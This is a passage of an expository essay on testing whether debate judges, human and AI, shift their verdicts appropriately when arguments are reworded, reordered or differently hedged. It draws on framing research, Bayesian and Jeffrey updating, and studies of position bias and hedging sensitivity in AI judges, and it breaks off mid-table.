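Hints of this kind do not clearly explain the choices in the disease problem. McKenzie and colleagues concede this, though they defend framing effects on other grounds. Both programmes are described in the same frame, so a hint could explain the choices only if describing outcomes as lives saved somehow suggested that the certain programme was better than the gamble. The researchers know of no good evidence that it does.

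Alternatively, the descriptions may never have been equivalent. The original problem gives both outcomes of the gamble, but for the first programme it gives only the number of people who will be saved, 200, and the reader has to work out what happens to the other 400. When Kühberger (1995) added that 400 people would not be saved, the framing effect disappeared.

Mandel (2014) proposed that people read "200 people will be saved" as "*at least* 200 people will be saved". People often use numbers this way in conversation. Someone who says they have 10 dollars for a taxi may well have 12. On this reading, "400 people will die" means that at least 400 will die, so *at most* 200 will survive. The certain programme then saves at least as many people as the gamble does on average in the first version, and at most as many in the second, so the majority chose sensibly both times. The framing effect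 vanished when Mandel added "exactly" to the numbers and returned when he added "at least".

McKenzie and colleagues doubt that this explanation covers framing effects generally. People also respond to gains and losses in gambles for money, where someone offered a sure 500 dollars is unlikely to think it might turn out to be 700. Their objection limits how widely the explanation applies, but does not refute it for problems about lives and diseases.

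The same ambiguity can occur in an argument. Suppose A says, "Of 100 exposed workers, 30 fell ill", and a tester changes this to "Of 100 exposed workers, 70 stayed well." A judge who reads each number as a minimum will take the first sentence to mean 30 or more cases and the second to mean 30 or fewer, so the edit weakens the evidence even though the arithmetic is correct. A tester can avoid this by giving both numbers in both versions and changing only the grammar or emphasis, or can check for it by asking judges afterwards how many workers they think fell ill.

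### When no option is best

McKenzie and colleagues also offer a defence that doesn't depend on what the words convey. Description invariance assumes that a rational person has complete preferences, meaning that for any two options they either prefer one or are exactly indifferent. If so, one option will usually be best, and someone who picks different options under different descriptions must have picked a worse one at least once.

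Real preferences may not be so precise. Suppose someone looking for a flat gives quiet between two and three times as much weight as space, but has no more exact view. A flat that scores 5 for quiet and 5 for space beats one that scores 4 and 6 at every weight in that range. The first flat also beats one that scores 4 and 7.5 at some of those weights, but loses to it at others. A slight improvement to either flat would not settle this second comparison, as it would if the person were exactly indifferent. They still have to choose, and if they choose one flat after reading one advertisement and the other after reading a different one, neither choice is a mistake.

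Kahneman and Tversky suggested that people who show framing effects wish they didn't. McKenzie and colleagues describe three experiments, not yet published in full, that test whether people accept description invariance once someone has explained it.

In the first, people considered a patient whose doctor could say either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. A pie chart showed that these were the same result. Just over half thought that being influenced by the doctor's wording would be in the patient's interest. Before answering, people read an argument that this would be a mistake, an argument that the wording might reveal the doctor's opinion, both, or neither. The arguments had no significant effect.

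In the second, people rated how lean some ground beef was after reading that it was "85% lean" and again after reading that it was "15% fat", and 45% gave different ratings. The researchers then showed the two descriptions side by side and let people revise their answers, and 15% did. On an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6, people rated responding differently to the two descriptions as slightly unreasonable, with an average of 4.7. After arguments for and against invariance, the average rose to 5.4, and only 2% changed their ratings of the beef.

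The third used a version of the disease problem, and its argument against invariance was that different descriptions can bring out different reasonable goals. The certain programme was chosen by 71% of participants when they read about lives saved and 55% when they read about deaths. About a fifth made different choices under the two descriptions. On average, participants thought it slightly reasonable to respond differently, and the arguments hardly changed this view. This result covers only the 53% who correctly answered a demanding question about the arguments.

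McKenzie and colleagues advise caution because their results may depend on how they worded the arguments, and they mention that another team got rather different results with a different method. The experiments undermine the claim that everyone wants to obey the rule, but they can't show that the rule is wrong, because a majority can approve of a bad inference.

### Choices and verdicts of fact

The defence from incomplete preferences is much weaker when a judge has to decide what is true. Two flats can both be acceptable, but the solvent either made the workers ill or it didn't. If a judge says yes to one wording and no to another, one of the verdicts is false, whatever the judge's values are.

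A false verdict can still be reasonable if the evidence supports a range of credences that includes the threshold. This is the part of the defence that carries over, but a tester can check its limits. Before the edit, the tester can ask the judge for the lowest and highest credence that seem reasonable. If the judge answers "0.45 to 0.60", the judge can plausibly claim that the evidence didn't settle the verdict at a threshold of 0.5. That claim isn't plausible if the judge answers "0.70 to 0.80" and then reverses the verdict after a force-preserving edit.

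McKenzie and colleagues' point about small improvements suggests another check, which is to add a weak but relevant piece of evidence. If the judge's range extends some distance on both sides of the threshold, this addition should not settle the question either. If it does settle the question for both wordings, the judge was probably just close to the threshold, and noise or a small response to the wording better explains the reversal.

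The defence also applies to one verdict at a time. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that two choices can each be acceptable but foolish together, as when someone chooses a pair of gambles that leaves them worse off, whatever happens, than the opposite pair would have. Judges contradict themselves if they see both wordings in one sitting, recognise that they state the same evidence and still give opposite verdicts. If they read the wordings weeks apart and don't remember the first, they may only have decided a close question differently each time.

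Some debate questions mix facts with values. The answer to "Was the factory safe enough?" depends partly on how much risk is acceptable, and a judge with no exact view about that could reasonably answer differently on two occasions. Rewording gives a tester clearer evidence when the question is factual, such as "Did the solvent make the workers ill?"

### Frames as perspectives

McKenzie and colleagues describe a more ambitious view, defended by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, that some decisions involve conflicting values and that a rational person needs to be able to look at such a decision from more than one side. They illustrate this with Sartre's story of a student torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his mother. Seeing the choice as a matter of social duty favours leaving, while seeing it as a matter of a son's duty favours staying. Bermúdez thinks someone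 who finds each description persuasive in turn may be reasoning well, since they need to enter both perspectives to compare them.

McKenzie and colleagues are sympathetic, but they object that it is hard to show that any particular framing effect reflects this kind of thinking. Each person in the disease experiment saw only one version, so their answers are no evidence that they considered both perspectives. Bermúdez himself applies the idea to self-control, fairness and cooperation, not to simple cases like the disease problem.

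His view gives a tester reason to be careful with moral questions, because retelling a conflict from another side may bring out a consideration that the first version did not emphasize. For a factual question, a new perspective can help the judge recall evidence or an alternative explanation. But once the judge has taken that evidence into account, it has no reason to keep changing its credence when the wording changes.

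In a debate, the judge is also likely to hear the other side's wording. In *Political Preference Formation* (2004), the political scientist James Druckman found that framing effects were much weaker among people who also received the opposing frame, or who discussed the problem with people who had read it. A tester who gives a judge A's argument on its own may therefore find a sensitivity to wording that B's reply would have removed. It is safer to reword A's sentence within the full debate. B's reply must still make sense afterwards, because B will look careless or dishonest if it quotes words that A no longer uses.

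### When the tester has picked the words

A judge who doesn't know that the tester picked the wording may still look for a hint in it. With the numbers used earlier, a judge who thinks A chose the words should lower their verdict by 1.4 decibans, and the tester would be wrong to call this a fault.

A judge who is told that a computer picked the words at random should not change the verdict because of them, but judges may not be able to use this information. In *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture*, Leong (2020) gave 439 students a version of the basketball problem. Some read that a fellow recruiter had chosen whether to report shots made or shots missed, and others read that a computer had decided at random. Both groups rated the player higher when they read about shots made, and the size of the effect did not differ detectably between them. In two further studies, describing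 a constraint that made one of the wordings harder for the speaker to use did not reduce the effect either.

One explanation is that people pick up hints from wording too quickly and automatically to stop on request. Leong cites Sher and McKenzie's comparison to a person whose nervous disorder turns up the corners of her mouth, who may still look happy to you even if you know about the disorder. Another explanation is that the hints were never the main cause, and a word like "made" simply leaves a better impression than "missed". The result alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

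Experiments that change the speaker's motives give more support to the first explanation. In *Friend or Foe?* (Leong and McKenzie, 2018), 73 pairs of students played a game in which one player chose a frame and the other used it to guess whether the reference point was high or low. For the first 16 rounds, both players scored a point for a correct guess. The first player chose informative frames, and the second drew the right inferences from them. For the next 16 rounds, the first player scored only when the guess was *wrong*. The frames were no longer related to the reference points, and the guessers stopped drawing systematic inferences from them. The cooperative rounds always came first, so practice or boredom may account for some of the change. The guessers also saw the result of their guess after each round, whereas the students in Leong's written problems had only a sentence of explanation.

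*From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) compared the two approaches in six experiments with 1,211 people. Making the speaker a competitor consistently reduced the framing effect, while limiting the speaker's freedom to choose a frame reduced it only sometimes, mostly when the same people saw both frames. People seem to find it easier to distrust a rival's wording than to ignore wording that nobody chose.

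Debaters compete to win, whether or not the judge reaches the truth. If a debater always uses whichever sentence sounds best, the judge learns nothing from that choice. A sensible judge may therefore already discount hints in a debater's wording, and a tester who estimates the value of these hints from friendly conversation will expect too large a shift in the verdict.

A tester can investigate why a rewording shifts verdicts by giving judges different accounts of where the text came from. The tester tells some judges that the debater wrote the words to win, as in an ordinary debate, and tells others that the wording was picked at random from two versions. If verdicts shift only in the first group, the judges were probably treating the wording as a clue. If they shift equally in both, the second group made an error, because a randomly picked wording should not change the verdict. This doesn't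 prove that these judges would make the same error in a real debate, where someone has chosen the words. The experiments above all used people, so a tester with an AI judge has to check separately whether such an explanation affects the model's verdicts.

Leong and colleagues' third group suggests a way to avoid some of the difficulty, which is to have both versions say that the player made 40% of his shots and missed 60%. The judge then has less to infer from the wording, but the tester is no longer studying the sentence that debaters would naturally write.

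### Ease of reading

Even a rewording that keeps every fact and gives no hint may make a sentence easier to read. People tend to believe statements that are easy to process, including ones they have encountered before, because repetition makes a statement easier to process. Reber and Unkelbach (2010) argue in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* that this tendency can be justified. If most of the statements a person encounters are true, a statement that feels familiar is more likely to be true than one that doesn't, so ease of processing is a reliable cue to truth.

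Whether ease of reading is a reliable sign of truth depends on where the statements come from. Suppose that in everyday life 60% of true statements and 40% of false ones read easily. Ease then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, or 1.8 decibans, as much as the timing of the illness contributes in the solvent case. Now suppose that a debater trained to win makes 95% of statements read easily, whether or not they are true. The ratio is then 1, and ease is not evidence either way. If the debater works harder to make false statements read easily than true ones, the ratio falls below 1, and ease becomes slight evidence that a statement is false.

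A judge who brings the everyday habit into the debate will therefore give polished sentences 1.8 decibans too much weight, which is enough to change the verdict in a close case. If B's objection about age were only worded more smoothly, the sceptical judge's odds on the claim would fall from 1.2:1 to 0.8:1, and the judge would find for B.

A clearer sentence can also legitimately help a bounded judge, as the forty-step proof did. A tester can separate this help from the effect of mere ease of reading by making the same improvements to sound arguments and to arguments with a known flaw. If clearer writing helps judges check the reasoning, they should accept more of the sound arguments and reject more of the flawed ones. If their credence rises as much for the flawed arguments as for the sound ones, they are responding to the ease itself, which is an error in a debate where both sides write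 fluently.

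## Changing the order

Reordering an argument keeps all its words, so a tester doesn't have to check whether a new phrase means the same as the old one. An ideal judge, who updates by Bayes' rule, should reach the same credence whatever order the evidence comes in. But this holds only if moving an item doesn't change what evidence it provides, and in a debate moving an item often does change that.

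### Why the order drops out

The likelihood ratios in the solvent case (4 for the records, 1.5 for the timing and 1/2 for the workers' age) have the same product in any order.

| Order | After one item | After two | After all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records, timing, age | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Age, records, timing | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Timing, age, records | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.75 |

The intermediate credences differ. With a threshold of 0.5, a judge who had to decide after one item would find for A in the first row and for B in the second. A tester should therefore compare only the verdicts that judges give after reading everything.

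The result holds even if the items aren't independent. Suppose the workers' age partly explains the records. A judge who hears about age first gives it a ratio of 1/2, and then gives the records a ratio of only 3, because older workers would fall ill more often anyway. The product is 1.5. A judge who hears the records first gives them the full ratio of 4 and must then give age a ratio of 3/8, so the product is again 1.5. The order of the items can properly change how strong each one seems, but it shouldn't change the total.

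### Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence

The usual form of Bayes' rule applies when the judge learns each item for certain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for experiences that only make a person more or less sure of something, such as looking at a blurred document.

Let E be the statement that a clinic's log shows a cluster of illness among exposed workers. The judge gives the claim a probability of 0.9 if E is true and 0.2 if it is false. Jeffrey's rule keeps these two numbers fixed and averages them, using the new probability of E:

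P(claim) = 0.9 × P(E) + 0.2 × P(not-E)

If the judge looks at a blurred copy of the log and gives E a probability of 0.8, the probability of the claim becomes 0.72 + 0.04 = 0.76. If the judge then looks at another copy and gives E a probability of 0.6, the probability of the claim becomes 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62. In the reverse order, the judge ends at 0.76. The order matters because each new probability for E replaces the previous one, so the last look determines the final probability of the claim.

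Wagner, in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, argues that the two orders don't involve the same learning. The figure of 0.6 is the judge's opinion of E given everything so far, including the earlier look. To isolate what one look adds, the philosopher Hartry Field had proposed in 1978 comparing the odds of E after it with the odds before it. If E starts at 0.5, the factors are:

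| Look | Factor if 0.8 comes first | Factor if 0.6 comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Puts E at 0.8 | 4 | 2.67 |
| Puts E at 0.6 | 0.375 | 1.5 |

The look that leaves E at 0.6 is evidence against E in one order and evidence for it in the other. If the judge applies the same factors, 4 and 0.375, in reverse order, E falls from 0.5 to 0.27 and then rises to 0.6. The claim ends at 0.62 in either order. Wagner reports a proof that matching factors guarantee this agreement and that, outside some special cases, nothing else does.

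The factors have to be ratios of new odds to old odds. Jeffrey tried dividing each new probability by the old one instead, but the resulting probabilities may not add up to 1. In this example, the look that lowers the probability of E from 0.8 to 0.6 would multiply it by 0.75 and multiply the probability of not-E by 2. If that look came first, when both probabilities were 0.5, they would become 0.375 and 1, which add up to 1.375. According to Wagner, Jeffrey found a remedy but never discussed the problem in print.

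Field also interpreted his factor as the direct effect of a stimulus on the observer. Daniel Garber objected that repeating the same stimulus would then push anyone towards certainty. Wagner thinks the mathematics still works without that interpretation. A second look at the same copy in the same light adds hardly any evidence, so it seems right that its factor should be near 1.

Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, defended the rule without restating its inputs. As Cassell (2019) explains in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, Lange's point is that reversing the numbers does not reverse the experiences behind them, so the rule hasn't treated the same experiences differently. Cassell replies that there is still a fault, either in the rule, because the order of its inputs matters, or in the inputs, because they are the wrong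 kind of thing to reorder.

A tester can leave that dispute open, because an edit test moves a fixed piece of text and the tester can ask what that text adds. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) confirms that methods which treat uncertain evidence as likelihoods give the same result in any order. When a debate quotes experts, the effect of order therefore depends on how they report their evidence. "My test favours E by 4 to 1" can go anywhere, but "Taking everything into account, I put E at 0.6" may include what an earlier expert said, so a judge who reads it first could reasonably take it differently.

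### Four things a tester can reorder

"Changing the order" can mean rearranging the sentences within a speech, swapping the sides' positions on the page, swapping the debaters' labels or reordering the speaking turns. An experiment that changes several of these at once can't show which one the judge responded to.

Moving sentences within a speech is harmless if each sentence means the same in its new place. But a move can change what "this" refers to or what "therefore" follows from, and it can also change the apparent order of events. "The workers handled the solvent and fell ill" suggests that the exposure came first and perhaps caused the illness. "The workers fell ill and handled the solvent" suggests the opposite sequence, which would count heavily against the claim. In the solvent case, A says that exposure came before illness, so swapping A's two sentences leaves no doubt about the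 timing. Without that premise, the order in which A mentions the events might be the judge's only evidence of when they happened.

The order of the speeches on the page should not affect the verdict if both debaters wrote without seeing each other's text and the judge knows this. A judge who doesn't know may assume that the second speech replies to the first and wonder why it ignores the first speech's best point. The tester can prevent this by telling the judge that neither debater saw the other's text.

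Labels such as "Debater A" and "Debater B" are also arbitrary, unlike a description such as "the company's doctor". If the first speech is always labelled "Debater A", swapping the speeches changes both their positions and their labels. To separate the two effects, the tester needs four versions, with each speech in each position under each label. The tester also has to change every cross-reference to match the labels, or a debater will appear to attack its own argument.

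### An objection that nobody answers

Changing the speaking turns is different because it changes who had a chance to reply. Suppose B raises the workers' age and A speaks again without addressing it. If A had a good answer, such as a comparison of workers of the same age, A would probably have used it, so A's silence is evidence that A had none. If B raises the same point after A's last speech, A's silence is not evidence of this, because A could not have replied.

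Suppose A would have a good answer with probability 0.7 if the solvent made the workers ill and 0.3 if it didn't, and would always give any good answer it had. A's silence then has a probability of 0.3 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is 3/7, or −3.7 decibans. The judge who would have ended at 0.75 should now end at 0.56, and the more sceptical judge should fall from 0.55 to 0.34 and find for B. If B speaks after A's last turn instead, with both sides' words unchanged, A's silence has a probability of 1 either way, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the judges should stay at 0.75 and 0.55.

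The size of this shift depends on how reliably debaters use the answers they have. If A leaves out a good answer one time in five, perhaps for lack of space, the probabilities of silence become 0.44 and 0.76, and its weight shrinks to −2.4 decibans. The judge may also suspect that B raised an objection late because A had a good answer, but the timing is evidence of this only if B was free to raise the objection earlier.

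Courts differ over who speaks last. Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025), note that the defendant in a UK criminal trial may make final representations before the verdict, whereas in the US the government usually argues first, the defence responds and the government then rebuts. A US juror could fairly fault the defence for ignoring a point in the government's first speech, but not for failing to answer one raised only in the rebuttal.

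### How people respond to order

The best-known account of order effects in people is the belief-adjustment model, which the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn set out in 1992. In this model, a person adjusts their current opinion as each item arrives. A primacy effect occurs when the early items end up with too much influence, and a recency effect when the late ones do.

A simple version of the arithmetic shows how recency can arise. Suppose an item in favour of a claim closes half the gap between the current opinion and 1, and an item against it removes half of the current opinion. Starting from 0.5:

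- favourable, then unfavourable: 0.5 → 0.75 → 0.375
- unfavourable, then favourable: 0.5 → 0.25 → 0.625

The unfavourable item lowers the opinion more when the opinion is already high, and the favourable item raises it more when it is low, so whichever comes last has the larger effect. If two favourable items each halve the remaining gap, the opinion ends at the same place in either order. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) explains that the model therefore predicts no order effect when all the evidence points the same way. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency in experiments with conflicting evidence, and the effect was larger when the conflicting items differed more in strength. It persisted even after training meant to help people understand the task.

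The predictions also depend on when people give their opinion. For short, simple tasks, Hogarth and Einhorn predicted recency if people give an opinion after each item and primacy if they give one only at the end. For complex tasks, such as legal cases, they predicted recency in both conditions, because holding a lot of evidence in memory is hard and people would instead update their opinion as they read.

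Qiao and Lagnado tested this with 159 people and a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English mother whose convictions for murdering her two sons were later overturned. The case had four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Some people judged the probability of guilt after every piece, and others only after each set of four.

People who judged after every piece of evidence gave an average final probability of 0.67 when the prosecution evidence came last and 0.48 when the defence evidence did. A single judge who went from one figure to the other would move by 3.4 decibans and cross a threshold of 0.5. The verdicts also shifted with the order. Among those who judged after each set, the order had no detectable effect, contrary to what Hogarth and Einhorn predicted for complex tasks. In a second study, 93 people judged the first set piece by piece and the second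 set as a whole, and the order again had no detectable effect.

The researchers also asked people how probable each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent, then used Bayes' rule to predict each next judgement. The judgements of people who responded after each piece did not differ significantly from these predictions at any stage, even though their final judgements depended on the order. Order may have affected how strong each piece seemed. That isn't a mistake in itself, as the example with age and the records showed, but consistent strengths would have produced the same total in both orders. A tester who checks only whether each step follows from the last could miss the effect of order on the final judgement.

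Recency effects have also appeared in other mock trials where jurors didn't give a judgement after every piece of evidence. *Order as a Form of Persuasion* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2022) reports that 32% of mock jurors convicted when the incriminating evidence came first and the exonerating evidence last, compared with 40% when the presentation was balanced. So asking for only one verdict at the end may reduce order effects, but a tester can't count on it to remove them.

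### Position swaps with AI judges

For AI judges, the usual test is to swap two opposing arguments and ask for the verdict again. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, did this with nine models on tasks such as deciding whether a chatbot's reply was harmful or whether an AI had written a text. Swapping the arguments changed between 1.9% and 6.4% of verdicts, depending on the model. The researchers also repeated an identical prompt ten times. These are the results for four of the nine:

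| Judge | Changed after a swap | Changed on identical repeats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Grok-4.1 Reasoning | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.4% | 5.3% |

For two of these models, the swap changed fewer verdicts than repetition did, so their swap rates are not evidence of position bias. However, the two columns may not be directly comparable, because *Jagged Judges* describes the repetition rate in two ways. A worked example uses the share of individual repeats that differ from the original verdict, but a note to the results by task describes the rate as any change across ten repeats. Under the second definition, a verdict has ten chances to change with repetition and only one with a swap.

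The task mattered at least as much as the model. When judges had to answer yes or no, swaps changed 10.8% of verdicts on whether an AI had written a text, but 0.3% of verdicts on whether an answer to a political question hedged. Most of the datasets deliberately contained borderline items, so swaps would probably change fewer verdicts on ordinary items.

The share of verdicts that change also doesn't show which position the judge favors. Suppose swapping the order changes 6 verdicts out of 100. If the judge chose whichever argument came first in all six cases, it probably has a position bias. If it chose whichever came first in three cases and whichever came second in the other three, noise would explain the changes just as well. The tester should count the changes that favor each position separately.

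Researchers often try to cancel position bias instead of measuring it. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, had AI judges compare opposing answers to questions on which people disagree, and switched which side came first in half of the cases. This stops the bias from favouring one side overall, but it doesn't correct individual verdicts. A judge that always picked the first answer would pick "yes" half the time and look balanced. Running every question in both orders reveals this bias, but requires twice as many judgements.

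### Which reorderings preserve force

A tester can treat a reordering as preserving the argument's force if the judge learns the same things from both versions, including when events happened, who could have answered each point, and whether anyone had a reason to choose that order. Each item must also contribute its own evidence, not an overall opinion that depends on the items before it.

Swapping A's sentences about the records and the timing meets this standard if the judge knows that the tester picked their order at random. Printing B's opening speech above A's also meets it if the judge knows that neither debater had seen the other's speech. Moving B's objection from before A's last speech to after it does not meet the standard. A tester who wants to study that change should treat it as a force-changing edit and estimate the due shift by giving debaters a chance to answer an objection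 and counting how often they do.

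## Changing hedges, quantifiers and stated conditions

Unlike reordering, changing a hedge, a quantifier or a stated condition usually changes what the speaker claims, so it usually changes how strong the argument is.

These edits can change a claim's coverage or its firmness. Coverage is the range of cases the claim applies to, such as some workers or all of them. Firmness is how strongly the speaker commits to the claim, so "the records prove" is firmer than "the records suggest". Either can change without the other, so a claim can be broad but tentative, as in "Perhaps every exposed worker fell ill", or narrow but firm, as in "Two exposed workers definitely fell ill".

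### What a quantifier is worth

Suppose the factory has three departments, and A reports in which of them exposed workers fell ill more often than unexposed ones. Each department would show this excess with probability 0.8 if the solvent is harmful and 0.4 if it is harmless. Assume also that the departments' results are independent of one another, given whether the solvent is harmful.

| A's wording | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Weight in decibans |
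|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In all three departments" | 0.512 | 0.064 | 8 | +9.0 |
| "In some departments", read as at least one | 0.992 | 0.784 | 1.27 | +1.0 |
| "In some departments", read as some but not all | 0.480 | 0.720 | 0.67 | −1.8 |

Logicians use "some" to mean "at least one". But a judge who thinks A would have said "all three" if that were true should take "some" to mean "not all", which makes A's premise evidence against A's claim. If this is the only evidence and the judge starts at even odds, changing "all three" to "some" should lower the judge's credence from 0.89 to 0.56 on the first reading and to 0.40 on the second, so whether the verdict should change depends on how the judge reads "some". A tester can avoid this ambiguity by giving the number of departments.

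Wider coverage does not always make an argument stronger. Suppose A says, "When the ventilation was off, exposed workers fell ill far more often." Deleting the first five words makes the claim cover more of the working day, but it also removes a clue. Vapour builds up without ventilation, so the condition points to the solvent, and it is hard to see how the workers' age could produce the same pattern. If A had instead said, "Among workers over sixty, the exposed ones fell ill far more often", deleting the condition would take away a comparison that partly answers B's objection about age. In both cases, the edit widens the claim and may weaken the argument. (Chen and colleagues class the deletion of a condition as a change in firmness, though it changes coverage as well.)

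### Summaries that widen a claim

AI models often broaden claims without being asked. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected ten models' summaries of journal abstracts and medical articles, 4,900 in all, and checked them for three ways of broadening a conclusion. A summary could replace a quantified claim with a generic, a statement about a whole category with no quantifier, such as "parental warmth is protective". It could put a past-tense result into the present tense, so that it no longer referred only to the people in the study. Or it could turn a finding into a recommendation.

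Three of the newer models, ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 70B and DeepSeek, overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by models as in summaries by medical experts. Across the models, the most common change was from a quantified claim to a generic one.

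Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies raised the odds of a broad conclusion by about 90% compared with a simple request for a summary. Setting the temperature to zero instead of 0.7 lowered them by 76%.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared each summary with its source and did not ask whether the evidence might have justified the broader claim. They ran their last tests in March 2025, so current models may do better or worse. The finding matters to any tester who has a model write the edits. Suppose A says, "In 12 of 15 weeks, exposed workers fell ill more often", and a model paraphrases this as "Exposed workers fall ill more often." If the tester assumes that the paraphrase keeps the meaning, and the judge changes its verdict because the claim has changed, the tester will wrongly count that as an error.

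### Why the direction depends on the question

The edit to A's hedge in the solvent case changes "suggest" to "show". How the judge should respond depends on what the judge has to decide and what the judge knows about A.

| Question for the judge | What the judge knows | Response due to "show" |
|---|---|---|
| Did the solvent make the workers ill? | A hedges only when the records require it | Credence rises from 0.75 to 0.82 |
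| Did the solvent make the workers ill? | A's choice of verb has nothing to do with the records | No change |
| Does A's claim go further than the records? | The records have gaps and only suggest a link | Verdict turns against A |

To see where the 0.82 comes from, suppose that a complete set of records would show this pattern of illness with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.15 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 6. For a set with gaps, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, which give the earlier ratio of 4. If A writes "show" only for complete records and "suggest" only for records with gaps, the edit raises the ratio from 4 to 6. The final odds are then 6 × 1.5 × 1/2 = 4.5, or a credence of 0.82. The edit should therefore shift the judge's log odds by 1.8 decibans.

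A debater who wants to win will probably write "show" more often than that. Suppose that complete and incomplete records are equally common, and that A writes "show" for all the complete sets and half of the incomplete ones. The probabilities of finding this pattern and reading "show" are:

- if the claim is true, 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.65
- if the claim is false, 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.125

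The ratio for "show" falls to 5.2, the due shift falls to 1.1 decibans, and the judge should end just below 0.80. A regulator who acts only at 0.8 or above should therefore act on A's firmer wording if A is scrupulous, but not if A exaggerates this much. If A chooses the verb regardless of the records, both verbs have the same ratio and the edit should not move the judge. It also should not move a judge who has already read the records.

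The last row of the table covers questions about the wording itself. Chen and colleagues studied a question of this kind when they measured how often AI judges notice a removed hedge. Their results can't show how the same judges would respond if asked whether the underlying claim was true.

An edit to B's hedge has the opposite effect. If B's objection changes from "The exposed workers may have been older" to "The exposed workers were older", a judge who trusts B should become less sure that the solvent did any harm.

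### How people respond to hedges

People seem to respond differently to an argument depending on which part of it is hedged. Britt, Durik and colleagues (2008), in *The Effects of Hedges in Persuasive Arguments*, argue that hedges on statements of data can hinder persuasion, as can colloquial hedges on interpretations of the data. In the solvent case, "The exposed workers seem to have fallen ill more often" hedges the data, and "So the solvent is probably to blame" hedges the interpretation. A reader might well object more to the first. People expect some doubt about causes, but anyone with the records can count the cases, so hedging the count suggests that the records are bad or that A hasn't checked them.

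Hedges can also affect trust in a claim and trust in its speaker differently. *Generics in science communication* reports that people and AI models judged scientific conclusions with "might" or "the study suggests" to be less generalisable than bare generics (b = −0.30, where b is the estimated difference in rating) and less credible (b = −0.14). They also judged past-tense conclusions, which limit the claim to the people studied, to be less generalisable than bare generics (b = −0.36), but slightly more credible (b = 0.05).

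The review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* separates hedging words from stated limitations, such as a warning that the sample was small. In one experiment it describes, college students read news articles about cancer research with either many limitations or very few. When the scientist who had done the research stated the limitations, the students rated that scientist as more trustworthy and no less expert.

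Both responses could be reasonable. The judge in the earlier example thinks there is a 0.6 chance that A is reliable and therefore gives A's report of the records 2.4 decibans. Suppose a hedge reduces the ratio of the records from 4 to 3 (0.75 against 0.25). If the judge's trust in A stays at 0.6, the report is now worth 2.0 decibans. But if the judge takes the hedge as a sign that A is careful, and trust rises to 0.8, the report is worth 3.1. Adding a hedge can therefore make the argument stronger, so a tester who assumes it must lower the judge's credence could mark a sensible judge as wrong.

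Some hedges make a speaker sound more confident. A study by the marketing professor Jonah Berger and others, described in Penn Today, found that hedges were most persuasive when they expressed a personal view and suggested a high likelihood, as in "I think this will almost certainly work". The researchers told SmartCompany that the style of hedge mattered less when the speaker knew little about the subject. We would expect this of rational listeners, since an ignorant speaker's confidence isn't good evidence.

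Vague wording can also make weak evidence look stronger. Alvarez-Vargas, Braithwaite and colleagues (2023), in *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, found that causally ambiguous statistical language can make a study seem better and more relevant to policy. For example, a judge may take "exposure predicts illness" to mean that the solvent causes illness, while A can later insist that the claim was only about correlation. Replacing "predicts" with "causes" would make A's claim stronger but might make it less persuasive, because the judge would then ask for proof of causation.

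*Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, however, reports an experiment with Chinese readers in which vague sources and vague numbers were associated with more frequent rejection of debunked claims. Rejecting those claims was correct, but the result doesn't show whether the readers had become better at telling true claims from false ones or just more suspicious of vague claims. To find out, a tester would have to make true claims vague as well.

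### "A chance" and "doubtful"

Words for probability, such as "likely" and "doubtful", raise a further difficulty because they express how probable a claim is and also direct attention to reasons for or against it. A toxicologist who thinks there is a 30% probability that a solvent is harmful could say "There is a chance that it's harmful" or "It's doubtful that it's harmful." The first phrase prompts the listener to think of reasons why the solvent might be harmful, and the second of reasons why it might not be.

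A judge may reasonably infer that someone who says "a chance" had expected the probability to be lower, just as "half full" implies that the cup used to be emptier. A tester who matched the phrases by their numbers alone would miss this and call the edit force-preserving. Judges may also disagree about the numbers, with one taking "a chance" to mean 10% and another 40%.

The tester can help separate these explanations by asking the judges what probability they think the speaker had in mind. If their answers differ between the two phrases, the edit changed the size of the stated probability. If the answers are the same but the judges' own credences differ, the direction of the phrase is probably responsible. The tester could also put "30%" in both versions and vary only the phrase around it.

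### Hedged answers and AI judges

In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called EMBER to test AI judges on hedged answers. They took the 20 most common expressions of certainty and the 20 most common expressions of uncertainty in AI output, had GPT-4o insert them into existing answers, and corrected the results by hand.

In the first of two tasks, the judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the candidate was correct. These are the percentages of correct verdicts on answers that GPT-4 had written:

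| Judge | Right answers, plain | Right answers, hedged | Wrong answers, plain | Wrong answers, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 47.8 | 46.8 | 87.2 |
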